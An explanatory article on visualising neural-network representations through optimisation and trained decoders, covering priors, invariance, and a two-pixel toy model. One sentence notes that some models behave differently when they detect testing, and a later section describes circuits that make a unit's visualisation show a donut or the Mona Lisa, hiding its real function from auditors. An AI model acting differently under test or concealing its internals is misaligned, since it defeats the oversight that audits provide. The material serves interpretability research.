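# Feature visualisation through decoders: when reconstructions reveal learned representations

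## What does it mean to visualise a representation?

Feature visualisation is a family of methods that turn the intermediate numbers a neural network computes into something a person can look at, usually a picture. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. A network that sorts photographs into categories takes in the colour values of every pixel, applies a long chain of simple arithmetic, and produces one score per category. The scores are easy to read, but a person can't make sense of a column of several thousand intermediate numbers by looking at it. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) traces the idea of turning such numbers back into inputs at least as far back as work by Linden and Kindermann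 in 1989.

People who check AI systems want such pictures because a network can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that two models can produce identical outputs in quite different ways, one of them a brittle shortcut, and that some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. A picture can sometimes expose the shortcut. For example, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, generated images that one network classed as dumbbells, and the dumbbells had a weightlifter's arm attached, perhaps because the training photographs never showed a dumbbell without one.

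### Layers, activations and features

A network computes in layers, each of which takes the numbers from the previous layer and computes new ones. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe image networks of 10 to 30 layers, in which the first layer responds to edges and corners, the middle ones to shapes such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to whole buildings or trees. The list of numbers that a layer computes for one input is the activation at that layer, and each position in the list is a unit, or neuron.

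*Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) lists the layers of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that much of the early work studied. A photograph of a flamingo enters as 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each, about 155,000 numbers. A unit in the first layer depends on a patch 11 pixels wide, so its value might reflect a bit of pink edge. A unit in the fifth convolutional layer depends on a patch 163 pixels wide. The next layers have 4,096 units each, all of which depend on the entire photograph, and the final layer has 1,000 units, one per category. The photograph produces a separate activation at each layer.

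The encoder is the part of the network up to the chosen layer, and the layer's representation is the way its activations encode inputs. A decoder is a second network that learns to turn those activations back into an image. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) examines a more modern encoder, the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. This encoder turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid with 768 numbers in each cell, or 150,528 numbers in total, as many as went in. A decoder then learns to map the grid back to pixels. The closer its output is to the original picture, the more detail the grid must have kept.

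A feature is a property of the input that a unit responds to. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes units in InceptionV1, another image classifier, that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation, and a unit in a later layer that responds to dog heads. Sometimes a direction, meaning a weighted combination of units, matches a feature better than a single unit does. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) added a unit for "black and white" to a unit for "mosaic" and obtained a direction whose picture was a black-and-white mosaic. A unit can also respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah, Cammarata and colleagues could find no subtle property that all three share.

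### Pre-images and invariance

An encoder gives each image exactly one activation, but different images can produce the same activation, and most of the difficulty in this subject comes from that. Any input that produces a given activation is a pre-image of it. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) write the full set of pre-images as all x* for which F(x*) = F(x), where F is the network up to some layer and x is the original image.

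That set usually has many members because networks discard information about the image. Many apply a step called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, so −3 and −5 become indistinguishable. Many also shrink the image as they process it, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. And where a layer has far fewer numbers than the image, as with AlexNet's 1,000 category scores, some different images must produce the same numbers.

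A layer is invariant to a change in the input, such as brightening a photograph of a dog, if the change leaves its activations the same. A classifier needs a lot of invariance because it should recognise a dog in sun or shade. Single units show a looser form of invariance. For example, the dog-head unit in InceptionV1 responds whichever way the head is turned.

A network can be so invariant that the pre-images of one activation include pictures any person would sort into different categories. Jacobsen and colleagues showed this with an image classifier that runs exactly in reverse. Its output is as long as its input and consists of 1,000 category scores plus a remainder that holds everything else about the image. They joined the category scores from one photograph to the remainder from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but produced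 exactly the same 1,000 category scores as the first. The classifier's error on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of the widely used VGG19. A search by gradient descent also found near-exact matches of the same kind for an ordinary network, ResNet-152.

In vision research, metamers are physically different stimuli that a person cannot tell apart. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) uses "model metamer" for an image that differs in content from a reference image but produces the same activation at a chosen layer of a network.

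Many pre-images are of little interest because they look like static, which no camera would produce. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore restrict the search to "natural pre-images", which look like real pictures. This requires an image prior, an assumption about what natural images look like, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. The prior makes the results legible, but part of what appears in the picture then comes from the prior rather than the activation.

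### Two different questions

"Visualising a representation" refers to two procedures that answer different questions. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) still divides the field between the two.

Feature inversion takes the whole activation a of one particular input and looks for images that would have produced it. The usual method searches for an image x that makes the squared distance ‖F(x) − a‖² small while also satisfying the prior; a trained decoder attempts this in a single pass. In their 2014 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi recovered five different images from AlexNet's 1,000 category scores for a single photograph, and wrote that to the model "all these images are practically equivalent". The differences among such reconstructions are informative. From the deepest layers, reconstructions of a flamingo photograph showed several copies of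 the bird or its parts at various positions and sizes, which suggests that those layers keep little information about where the bird was.

Activation maximisation needs no particular input and searches for an image that makes a chosen unit or direction respond as strongly as possible. For a direction with weights w, this means maximising the weighted sum w · F(x). Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did this for one unit of InceptionV1 and got what looked like the tops of dog heads, with eyes. When they generated several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. A photograph of a spoon with roughly the right colour and texture also activated it.

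The two questions are easy to confuse. A beak in an image reconstructed from a layer's activation does not imply that the layer has a beak unit, since hundreds of units may encode the beak together. Nor does a picture of the fur that excites one unit show how much of a particular dog photograph the layer preserves.

Some inversion methods use more information than the activation alone. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) proposes tracing a chosen feature back through the network using the internal state that the original input produced during the forward pass. This may well give a better account of how the activation arose. But the resulting picture then depends partly on the original image, so a sharp result is weaker evidence about what the activation itself contains.

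### A two-pixel example

A toy case shows the problem with nothing hidden. Suppose an image has only two pixels, with values x₁ and x₂, and the encoder has a single unit that outputs their sum:

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂

Suppose also that only two natural images exist, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that they are equally common. Each has one lit pixel and one dark pixel. The encoder receives an image and produces an activation of 1.

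An activation of 1 does not determine which image was encoded. Both natural images, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are pre-images because their pixels sum to 1. So are (0.5, 0.5), (0.3, 0.7) and, if pixels may take any value, (3, −2). The pre-images are all the points on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. The encoder is invariant to movement along that line, since adding any amount t to one pixel and subtracting it from the other leaves the activation at 1.

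A perfect image prior would rule out every point on the line except (1, 0) and (0, 1), but it could not choose between them. The two images are equally likely both before and after the activation is observed, so the activation holds no information about which pixel was lit. Any method that returns a single picture has to get the missing information from somewhere other than the activation. An optimiser stops at a point on the line that depends on its starting point and its prior, a decoder that minimises squared error returns the average (0.5, 0.5), and a decoder that samples returns one of the two natural images at random.

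The reconstruction depends on the encoder as well as the prior. If the unit had computed x₁ + 2x₂, the two natural images would have produced activations of 1 and 2. An activation of 1 would still have a line of pre-images, but only one would be natural, so a decoder that used the prior could recover the image exactly.

Activation maximisation on the original unit gives yet another result. With pixel values capped at 1, the sum is highest for the image (1, 1), in which both pixels are lit. This image correctly shows what the unit responds to, but it never occurs in this world, so it is a poor guide to the inputs the unit will actually receive.

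### Present, learned, used

Suppose the flamingo is clearly recognisable in a reconstruction. Three claims might follow, each needing stronger evidence than the one before: that the activation contains the information, that training put it there or shaped it, and that the network uses it.

Reconstruction most directly tests whether information is present in an activation. If a method with access only to the activation and a general prior recovers the bird's position, then the activation held that position, or at least something correlated with it. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) define what an activation represents as whatever a given readout procedure can recover from it. They added noise to VGG19 activations and then inverted them. In the lower and middle layers, the recovered images still correlated with the originals at 0.9 or better after the noise had cut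 the activation's correlation with its original value to about 0.3. Information can evidently be present in a very redundant form. Others reserve "represent" for information that serves some function in the rest of the system, and a fair amount of disagreement over what networks represent stems from this choice of definition.

Showing that the information is learned requires a comparison with an untrained network, because a network with random weights also passes along a lot of its input. In the two-pixel world, the sum might result from long training or from two weights that happened to start out equal, and the activation is 1 either way. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how much of a layer's input a decoder can recover from the trained layer and subtract how much it can recover from a random layer of the same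 shape. They call the difference learning-attributed recoverability, and found that it varied by architecture across nine image networks. A negative difference can also reflect learning, because training may teach a layer to discard the background, which makes the reconstruction worse.

It is harder still to show that a network uses the information. If the next layer of the two-pixel network multiplies the activation by zero, the total brightness is still present in the activation, and perhaps even learned, but it has no effect on later computation. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that feature visualisations can show compelling structure that is only weakly tied to the computation. They write that the usual test for use is to remove or change the information and see whether the later computation changes as expected.

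Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, ran a test of this kind on a vision transformer that counts black shapes on a grid. The network cuts the image into patches and keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch, plus one extra token that supplies the final answer. For each layer, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to read the total count from a single object's token. They also moved an object's token from a two-object image into a one-object image. In the final layers, the probe was right more than 90% of the time, but moving the token left the answer at 1. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but moving the token changed the answer to 2, even though that object appeared in both images.

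The experiment used one modest network, artificial images and only 20 pairs of images for the transplants, so it doesn't show how common the mismatch is. But one clear case is enough to show that we can't infer that a network relies on information just because a decoder can read it. The middle-layer result is less troubling than it looks. If transplanting a token changes the count, the token must carry something relevant to the count, and a linear probe that reads one token at a time may be too weak to extract it. A decoder's failure is therefore poor evidence that the information is absent.

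## How is an image found by optimisation, and can it be trusted?

Optimisation searches for an image using only the network under study and some basic assumptions about images, without a second network. The result depends on where the search starts and on those assumptions as well as on the network, so it is a less direct view of the network than one might expect. A network may also process an optimised image quite differently from a photograph.

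### Inverting an activation step by step

Mahendran and Vedaldi start from a target activation a, which some photograph produced at the chosen layer. The photograph itself plays no further part. The search begins with an image x of random noise and tries to minimise

E(x) = ‖F(x) − a‖² / ‖a‖² + λ₁R₁(x) + λ₂R₂(x)

Dividing the squared distance by ‖a‖² puts it on a similar scale for every layer. R₁ and R₂ are regularisers, penalties that express the image prior, and λ₁ and λ₂ are their weights.

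R₁ keeps pixel values in a sensible range by adding up the sixth power of every pixel's distance from the average value. Doubling that distance multiplies a pixel's penalty by 64, so R₁ barely affects ordinary pixels but strongly discourages extreme ones.

R₂, called total variation, favours smooth images. It compares each pixel with its neighbours to the right and below, and adds up the results over the whole image:

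R₂(x) = Σ [(x_right − x)² + (x_below − x)²]^(β/2)

With β = 1, the penalty for a change in brightness is the same whether the change is abrupt or gradual, and the reconstructions contained isolated spikes. With β = 2, the penalty for a single jump of 10 is ten times the penalty for ten steps of 1. This setting removed the spikes but blurred the edges. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose β = 2, so some of the blur in their pictures comes from the penalty rather than the network.

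The search reduces E with backpropagation, the procedure that also trains networks. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas inversion holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels. Backpropagation computes the gradient ∇E, which indicates how E would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Every step then moves against the gradient:

m ← 0.9m − η∇E(x)

x ← x + m

Here η is the step size, and m is the momentum, which carries over most of the previous step and so smooths out zigzags.

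In 2016 Mahendran and Vedaldi added jitter, which they took from Mordvintsev and colleagues. The search shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step, which penalises patterns that work only at one exact alignment and generally makes the pictures crisper. They ran 300 steps with jitter, then 50 without. On an ordinary processor the search took a few seconds for a shallow layer and a few minutes for a deep one, which is much slower than a trained decoder.

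### The starting point matters

The two-pixel encoder F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ shows what the search can and can't recover. With a target activation of 1 and no penalties, E = (x₁ + x₂ − 1)². The gradient is 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) for both pixels, so every step changes both by the same amount.

From (0, 0), with a step size of 0.1 and no momentum, the search moves to (0.2, 0.2), then (0.32, 0.32), and settles at (0.5, 0.5). From (0.9, 0), the sum is 0.1 too low, so each pixel gains 0.05 and the search ends at (0.95, 0.05). This result resembles the natural image (1, 0), but only because the search started near it. A search from (0, 0.9) would have ended at (0.05, 0.95).

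A smoothness penalty of λ(x₁ − x₂)² would remove this dependence, because only (0.5, 0.5) makes both terms zero. Every search would then give the same image, but that wouldn't show the image is accurate. It would be wrong, because neither natural image is smooth.

With real networks, Mahendran and Vedaldi start from random noise so that the starting point doesn't favour the original photograph. Differences between the reconstructions reveal what the layer ignores only if each search succeeded, since failed searches also differ from one another. To check this, they ran 24 searches for each of 24 photographs. With weak or moderate penalties, the errors had a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less, so the reconstructions matched about equally well. The errors varied more with the strongest penalties, which they used for AlexNet's deepest layers, so some of the variety among the deep reconstructions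 may come from the search rather than from the network's invariance.

### What AlexNet and VGG preserve

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of AlexNet for 100 photographs. They measured error as the distance between the activations of a photograph and its reconstruction, divided by the average distance between the activations of different photographs. The error rarely exceeded 20%, and it was 8.5% for the 1,000 category scores. In most cases, AlexNet put more than 80% of the reconstructions in the same category as the original.

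Reconstructions from the first few layers were almost exact copies of the photograph. Those from the later convolutional layers were fuzzier but still recognisable as that photograph. The layers with 4,096 units produced a jumble of parts similar but not identical to the original ones. Even the category scores seemed to preserve a few details of the individual image. The same was true of an abstract pattern that fits none of the categories, so these layers encode more than the objects AlexNet learned to name.

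Mahendran and Vedaldi later compared AlexNet with two stronger classifiers, VGG-M and the much deeper VGG-VD-16. VGG-M gave sharper reconstructions. VGG-VD-16 lost detail more gradually, and a fox's nose and eyes survived better in reconstructions from its deep layers. Its reconstructions also tended to enlarge things. For example, a monkey's eye was about 20% larger than in the original.

One way to test how much of a reconstructed image comes from the activation is to weaken the prior. When Mahendran and Vedaldi cut the smoothness penalty to a hundredth of its value, the error for the category scores fell from 8.5% to 5.3%, but with much weaker penalties the images barely resembled anything natural. So the images that best match an activation are not the ones a person can recognise.

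A smoothness penalty contains no information about foxes, so the fox's nose must come from the activation or from the network's weights, which shape the gradient at every step. The weights do seem to add content. Several reconstructions had large green areas, which Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute to the networks because the penalty treats all colours alike. A typical fox nose in a deep reconstruction could therefore reflect what the network associates with foxes in general. An unusual detail that recurs from many starting images is better evidence that the activation encoded this particular fox.

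### Maximising a single unit

Activation maximisation uses almost the same search, but replaces the distance to a target with the negative of one unit's activation:

E(x) = −Fᵢ(x)/Z + λ₁R₁(x) + λ₂R₂(x)

The constant Z depends on the largest activation that unit i reached on a set of real photographs, so the same penalties work for different units. The range penalty matters more here than in inversion because, in a network that doesn't normalise its activations, the search could otherwise raise the activation by increasing the image's contrast.

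Mahendran and Vedaldi visualised the first few units in each layer rather than picking the ones that looked best. In VGG-M, the first layer gave coloured edges and blobs. Later layers gave much more intricate patterns, some of which suggested objects, but they were hard to interpret clearly. The units for categories such as "black swan" and "tree frog" produced recognisable but scrambled parts of the animals.

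In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue that optimisation can separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely tends to accompany the cause. It would be easier to look through photographs for the ones that activate the unit most. But suppose the unit responds to grass, and most of the grass in the training photographs has cows on it. The photographs found this way would be full of cows. Optimisation wouldn't favour adding a cow to the image, because a cow wouldn't raise the activation.

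### Weak and strong priors

Without any prior, though, the search is unlikely to find grass either. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got images full of noise and fine repetitive patterns that made the unit respond strongly. They think these are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and deliberately to make a network give the wrong answer. They seem to arise partly because the layers that shrink the image pass the gradient back unevenly, in a checkerboard pattern.

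"Feature Visualization" arranges ways of regularising the search from weak to strong. Penalties on fine detail, such as total variation, are near the weak end, and they also suppress genuine edges. Randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image before each optimisation step works better, because only patterns that survive these changes keep the activation high. Priors learned from data are stronger still, and the strongest option is to select real photographs from a collection.

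One such learned prior is a trained image generator, a network G that turns a short list of numbers z into an image and has been trained to make those images look like photographs. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used one in 2016, in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*. The search adjusts z instead of the pixels to maximise Fᵢ(G(z)). The gradient passes back through the network under study and then through the generator. Every candidate is an image the generator can produce, so the search mostly cannot return static.

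Learned priors give the most photorealistic visualisations, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that it may be unclear which content came from the network and which from the prior. In the two-pixel world, for example, plain activation maximisation found (1, 1), which correctly shows that both pixels count. A generator trained on this world would produce only (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both give an activation of 1, so the search would return whichever it reached first. If that was (1, 0), the picture would look natural but wrongly suggest that the unit detects light on the left. A generator trained on photographs of cows in fields could put the cow back into the picture in the same way.

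A weak prior is better for finding out what drives a unit, and a strong one is better for seeing the kinds of input the unit will actually receive.

Researchers still use methods from the middle of this scale. *SALVE* (2025) starts from noise and uses total variation and random transformations to visualise features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies the 2017 method to directions that represent concepts such as "car" or "horse", and reports that plain optimisation still often produces fine patterns like those in adversarial examples.

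### Activation atlases

Visualising every unit separately produces very many pictures, and units rarely act alone. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, instead visualised combinations of units that occur together in real images. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and, for each one, recorded the activation at one random position, which is a list of perhaps 512 numbers. They used an algorithm called UMAP to place similar activations near each other on a flat map. Then they drew a grid over the map, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated one picture from each average.

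They call this last step feature inversion, but the search doesn't try to match the average v exactly. If h is the activation of the current image, it maximises

(h · v)^(n+1) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)^n

This objective is the dot product of the image's activation h and the vector v, multiplied by the nth power of the cosine of the angle between them. It mostly rewards images whose activation points in the same direction as v, so the pictures show which features occur together and in what proportions, but not how strong they were.

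In a middle layer, the resulting atlas has a region of animal heads that blends into fur, then legs, bare ground and finally water. Separate regions for windows, cranes and water contribute to the category "fireboat".

One picture associated with "great white shark" seemed to combine a shark's mouth with the red stitching of a baseball. Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top category changed to great white shark. They then tested ten patches devised this way on 1,000 photographs each, and the network's answer changed to the intended category about two times in five. This is much better evidence than the pictures alone, because the pictures led to a surprising prediction about the network's behaviour that often came true. But the patches came from selected comparisons between categories in a single network, so the result doesn't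 show how often such predictions succeed in general.

Averaging can also produce an activation that no natural image produces. The two-pixel encoder that computes x₁ + 2x₂ gives activations of 1 and 2 for the natural images (1, 0) and (0, 1). If both fall into the same grid cell, their average is 1.5. Minimising the squared distance to 1.5, starting from (0, 0), gives (0.3, 0.6), which is neither of the natural images. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen grid size can hide important features in the averages, and that the layout can be very sensitive to the settings of the mapping algorithm.

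### Networks that produce false pictures

The baseball patches suggest that optimised images and photographs can activate a network for the same reasons, but the reasons can also differ. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a donut.

They started with two units in InceptionV1: D, which responds to donuts, and F, which responds to feathers. They added a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from a visualisation search. This is an easy distinction, because the search starts from noise and never produces anything very like a photograph. Three more units complete the circuit:

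B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

The constant k is at least as large as any activation of D or F. For a photograph, E = 1, so B is zero, C equals F, and A responds to feathers. During a visualisation search, E = 0, so B equals D, C is zero, and A responds to donuts. The gradient then flows only through the donut branch, so the search produces an image of a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the final layer a circuit like this, which let them swap the units' visualisations or replace them with an arbitrary picture such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%, because the classifier E was right 99.49% of the time.

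A second method needs no classifier. Optimised images usually produce much larger activations than photographs do, so Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds any that a photograph produces. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

This is a serious problem for anyone auditing a network that somebody else supplied, because the supplier could hide a unit's real function without noticeably reducing performance. Geirhos and colleagues admit that a known trick would be easy to detect, but expect that a supplier could then devise another. Inversion can also be manipulated. Geirhos and colleagues cite work from 2015 in which Sabour and colleagues fooled Mahendran and Vedaldi's method by altering a network's hidden activations.

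But someone has to build these circuits on purpose. They show that a visualisation can be unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs, but they don't show whether this happens in ordinary networks.

### Do optimised images and photographs take the same path?

Geirhos and colleagues generated ten visualisations for each of ten categories from an unmodified InceptionV1, fed them back into the network, and compared the activations at each layer with those produced by photographs. They measured similarity by rank correlation, which is high when the same units are among the most active for both images. They rescaled it so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs from the same category, and 0 as similar as two from different categories.

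Throughout the first two thirds of the network, the visualisations scored close to 0, meaning that the activations for a cat photograph resembled those for a cat visualisation about as much as those for a pizza photograph. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

Ordinary unfamiliarity doesn't explain why optimised images fail the check. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with two other collections of photographs, one of which contains only objects outside the ImageNet categories. Photographs from the same category in these collections were still much more alike than visualisations and photographs were, except in the last few layers.

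This is good evidence that a picture of a category doesn't show how the network gets from a photograph to that category. It is weaker evidence against pictures of hidden units, because the check covered only the final category units of one network and one visualisation method. Part of the gap may be intended, because photographs of cows share grass and sky as well as cows, and a visualisation that leaves out the grass will produce less similar activations in the early and middle layers. A visualisation can also pass the check and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects only grass but whose visualisation shows realistic cows on grass.

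### What the maximum reveals about a unit

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a perfect visualisation would let a viewer predict a unit's activation for a new image. They assumed the viewer knows exactly which images activate the unit most and least, and what those two activations are.

Guessing the midpoint between a unit's maximum and minimum activations can never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no prediction method can guarantee a smaller error if the viewer knows only that the unit belongs to a neural network. For any method and any visualisation, there is a network with that visualisation for which the method is wrong by at least half the range on some image. The viewer also can't reliably tell whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

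The proof uses very simple functions. The input is one brightness value between 0 and 1, and two units both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1. One stays at its minimum until the brightness reaches 0.5 and then rises. The other rises immediately and reaches its maximum at 0.5. At that brightness they differ by the whole range, so any single prediction must be wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

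The same thing can happen in the two-pixel world. The units (x₁ + x₂)/2 and (x₁ + 2x₂)/3 both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 1), so their visualisations are identical. But the first gives 0.5 for both natural images, while the second gives 1/3 for one and 2/3 for the other, so you can tell which pixel was lit only from the second.

Extra knowledge about the unit helps little. Knowing that the activation never falls as the pixels get brighter isn't enough. Knowing a limit on how fast the activation can change helps if the limit is low enough. Of the function types Geirhos and colleagues considered, only constant functions and straight-line functions of a single input are guaranteed to be fully recoverable.

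The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed in the worst case, not how often training produces units that a viewer would misjudge, which Geirhos and colleagues leave as an open problem. It is compatible with experiments in which people predicted activations better than chance, since their guesses may happen to be right for the units tested. Researchers also usually have other evidence, including photographs that activate the unit to different degrees and the network's weights.

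Geirhos and colleagues call feature visualisations a useful tool, but recommend them for exploration rather than confirmation, and always together with other methods. The baseball experiment fits this advice, because the atlas supplied the hypothesis and the pasted patches tested it.

### Matching photographs instead of maximising

Geirhos and colleagues suggested either using networks with a more restricted structure or using visualisation methods that abandon maximisation. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) took the second approach in *VITAL*. They collect photographs from the category for a category unit, and the patches of photographs that activate the unit most for a hidden unit. They then search for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of the collected photographs or patches.

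The method sorts the activations from both distributions and minimises the squared differences between values of the same rank. Sorting discards position, so an object may appear anywhere in the image. But an image with twenty copies of a dog's eye would have too many high activations, so the optimisation penalises it. For hidden units, the method also weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the unit, which should keep grass out of the picture of a beak detector.

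The new method's images are much easier to recognise than those from the 2017 method. A ResNet-50 placed 99.9% of the new images in the intended category, compared with 21% of the older ones, even though the older search was designed to raise that category's score. CLIP, which was not used to make the images, correctly classified 67% of the new images, 7% of the older ones and 69% of real photographs.

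However, the photographs act as a strong prior. Görgün and colleagues avoid image generators because it is unclear what a generator adds to the image, but their method has a milder version of the same problem. If the search draws on photographs of candles, a recognisable candle is weak evidence that the unit detects candles. For hidden units, the result depends on how well the weighting separates the features that activate the unit from those that merely appear alongside them.

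The new method would probably also do well on the path check, since it is designed to make the activations in earlier layers resemble those of photographs. A pass would therefore mean less than for a method that didn't aim for this. A more convincing test would use the pictures to predict how the network responds to altered photographs, as Carter and colleagues did with the baseball.

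## How does a trained decoder rebuild an image, and why is it blurred?

A researcher can train a decoder on many pairs of activations and photographs instead of running a separate image search for each activation. Training can take a day, but each reconstruction is then almost instant. The decoder also learns an image prior from the photographs, so nobody has to write one by hand. Its reconstructions are usually blurred because of the training objective, and the blur shows roughly which parts of the image the activation doesn't determine.

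### Pairs of activations and photographs

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet. They kept AlexNet's weights fixed, ran the ImageNet training photographs through it, and recorded the layer's activation a for each photograph x. The decoder f then learned to turn a into a picture f(a), minimising the squared error ‖x − f(a)‖² averaged over all the photographs.

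The decoder for the 1,000 category scores starts with three layers of 4,096 units, and every unit in the first layer depends on all the scores. The decoder rearranges the third layer's 4,096 outputs into a grid of 4 by 4 cells with 256 numbers in each. Five "up-convolutional" layers then each double the grid's width and height, producing a picture of 128 by 128 pixels. Each of these layers puts every value in the top left corner of a two-by-two block and zeros in the other three places. It then computes every new value as a weighted combination of the 5 by 5 patch around it.

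Training the decoder requires only pairs of images and their features, not AlexNet's gradient, so the method also works where an optimiser has no gradient to follow. Dosovitskiy and Brox used it on local binary patterns, an older hand-designed image descriptor that records whether the pixels around a point are brighter than that point. In principle, the method would also work on brain recordings.

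### Why the best answer is an average

Take a single activation a. Many photographs could have produced it, but the decoder has to return the same picture g for all of them. Let m be the average of those photographs, with each one weighted by how often it occurs. Then for any g,

average of ‖x − g‖² = average of ‖x − m‖² + ‖m − g‖²

To see this, write x − g as (x − m) + (m − g) and multiply out the square. The cross term, 2(x − m) · (m − g), averages to zero because x − m does, by the definition of m. The first term on the right does not depend on g. The second is smallest when g = m, so the best possible decoder returns m. Dosovitskiy and Brox call m the expected pre-image, E[x | F(x) = a].

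In the two-pixel world, the natural images (1, 0) and (0, 1) both add up to an activation of 1. If the decoder returns (0.5, 0.5), its squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for either image. If it returns (1, 0), its error is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, which averages to 1. The grey picture therefore has the lower average error, even though it never occurs as a natural image. If (1, 0) were three times as common as (0, 1), the best output would be (0.75, 0.25), and the left pixel would be brighter purely because of the training images.

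The name "expected pre-image" is slightly misleading, because the average of several pre-images need not be a pre-image. It is one here, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. But suppose the encoder instead returned the larger of the two pixels, as the pooling steps in many image networks do. Both natural images would still give 1 and the decoder would still return (0.5, 0.5), but the activation of that picture would be only 0.5. An optimiser would move away from it because optimisation compares activations, whereas the decoder's training compares only pixels.

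### Reading the blur

The term that the decoder can't reduce, the average of ‖x − m‖², is the variance of the photographs that share the activation. It is a sum over pixels, and some parts of the picture can contribute much more than others. Where all the photographs show blue sky, the average is a clear blue. If an edge could be anywhere in a band ten pixels wide, the average is a smooth ramp across those ten pixels. Fine texture such as fur disappears first, because the position of each hair varies even when everything else is fixed. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore treat the amount of blur as a measure of the layer's invariance.

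The same averaging appears in video prediction, where the uncertainty is easier to vary. In *VFMF*, Boduljak, Lan and colleagues (2025) studied networks that predict the activations of future frames from those of past ones. Networks trained on squared error gave over-smoothed predictions, most severely when they had seen only one or two frames, because more futures were possible.

Blur is an imperfect guide to what information is missing, though. The average doesn't show how pixels depend on one another. It would also be (0.5, 0.5) if (0, 0) and (1, 1) were just as likely as the other two images, so it doesn't show that exactly one pixel is lit. A grey area could depict a grey wall or result from a complete lack of information. A real decoder also only approximates the expected pre-image, so some of the blur may arise because the decoder is too small or was trained on too few photographs.

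Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, tested this last possibility. They retrained DETR, a network that finds and labels the objects in a photograph, and ViT, a classifier, with an added reward for keeping the image recoverable. As they gave this reward more weight, the reconstructions became sharper and the networks did worse at their original tasks. A decoder of the same design could therefore produce sharp images when the activation held the detail, so most of the blur seems to come from detail the encoder discarded.

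### Colour and position in AlexNet

Dosovitskiy and Brox measured error as the distance in pixel values between a photograph and its reconstruction, divided by the average distance between two photographs. Reconstructions from AlexNet's convolutional layers looked very similar to the originals, though fine detail gradually decreased in deeper layers. The error about doubled between the last convolutional layer, CONV5, and the next layer, FC6, which has 4,096 units. Even so, reconstructions from the 1,000 category scores still had the right colours and put large objects in roughly the right places.

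This is hard to reconcile with the pictures that Mahendran and Vedaldi found by optimisation. Theirs were sharper, but in the higher layers the colours and positions were wrong. In the lower layers, their pictures also looked somewhat sharper than the decoder's but had much larger pixel errors, because small details were slightly out of place. Squared error penalises a misplaced sharp edge twice, once where the edge should be and once where it is, while a blurred edge is only partly wrong in both places. The measure therefore favours the decoder, which was trained to minimise it, and a lower pixel error doesn't by itself mean that the decoder's pictures are more informative.

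The two methods disagree about position. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search produced several flamingos in various places, which suggested that AlexNet's deepest layers keep little information about where the bird was, yet a decoder can recover its rough position from the category scores. The likely explanation is that position and colour affect the scores only slightly. The search matched the scores to within about 8.5%, and an image with the bird in the wrong place can fall within that margin. A decoder trained on many photographs can learn which slight differences go with which positions. So when optimisation returns varied images, the layer may not encode the feature that varies, or may encode it too faintly for the search to match.

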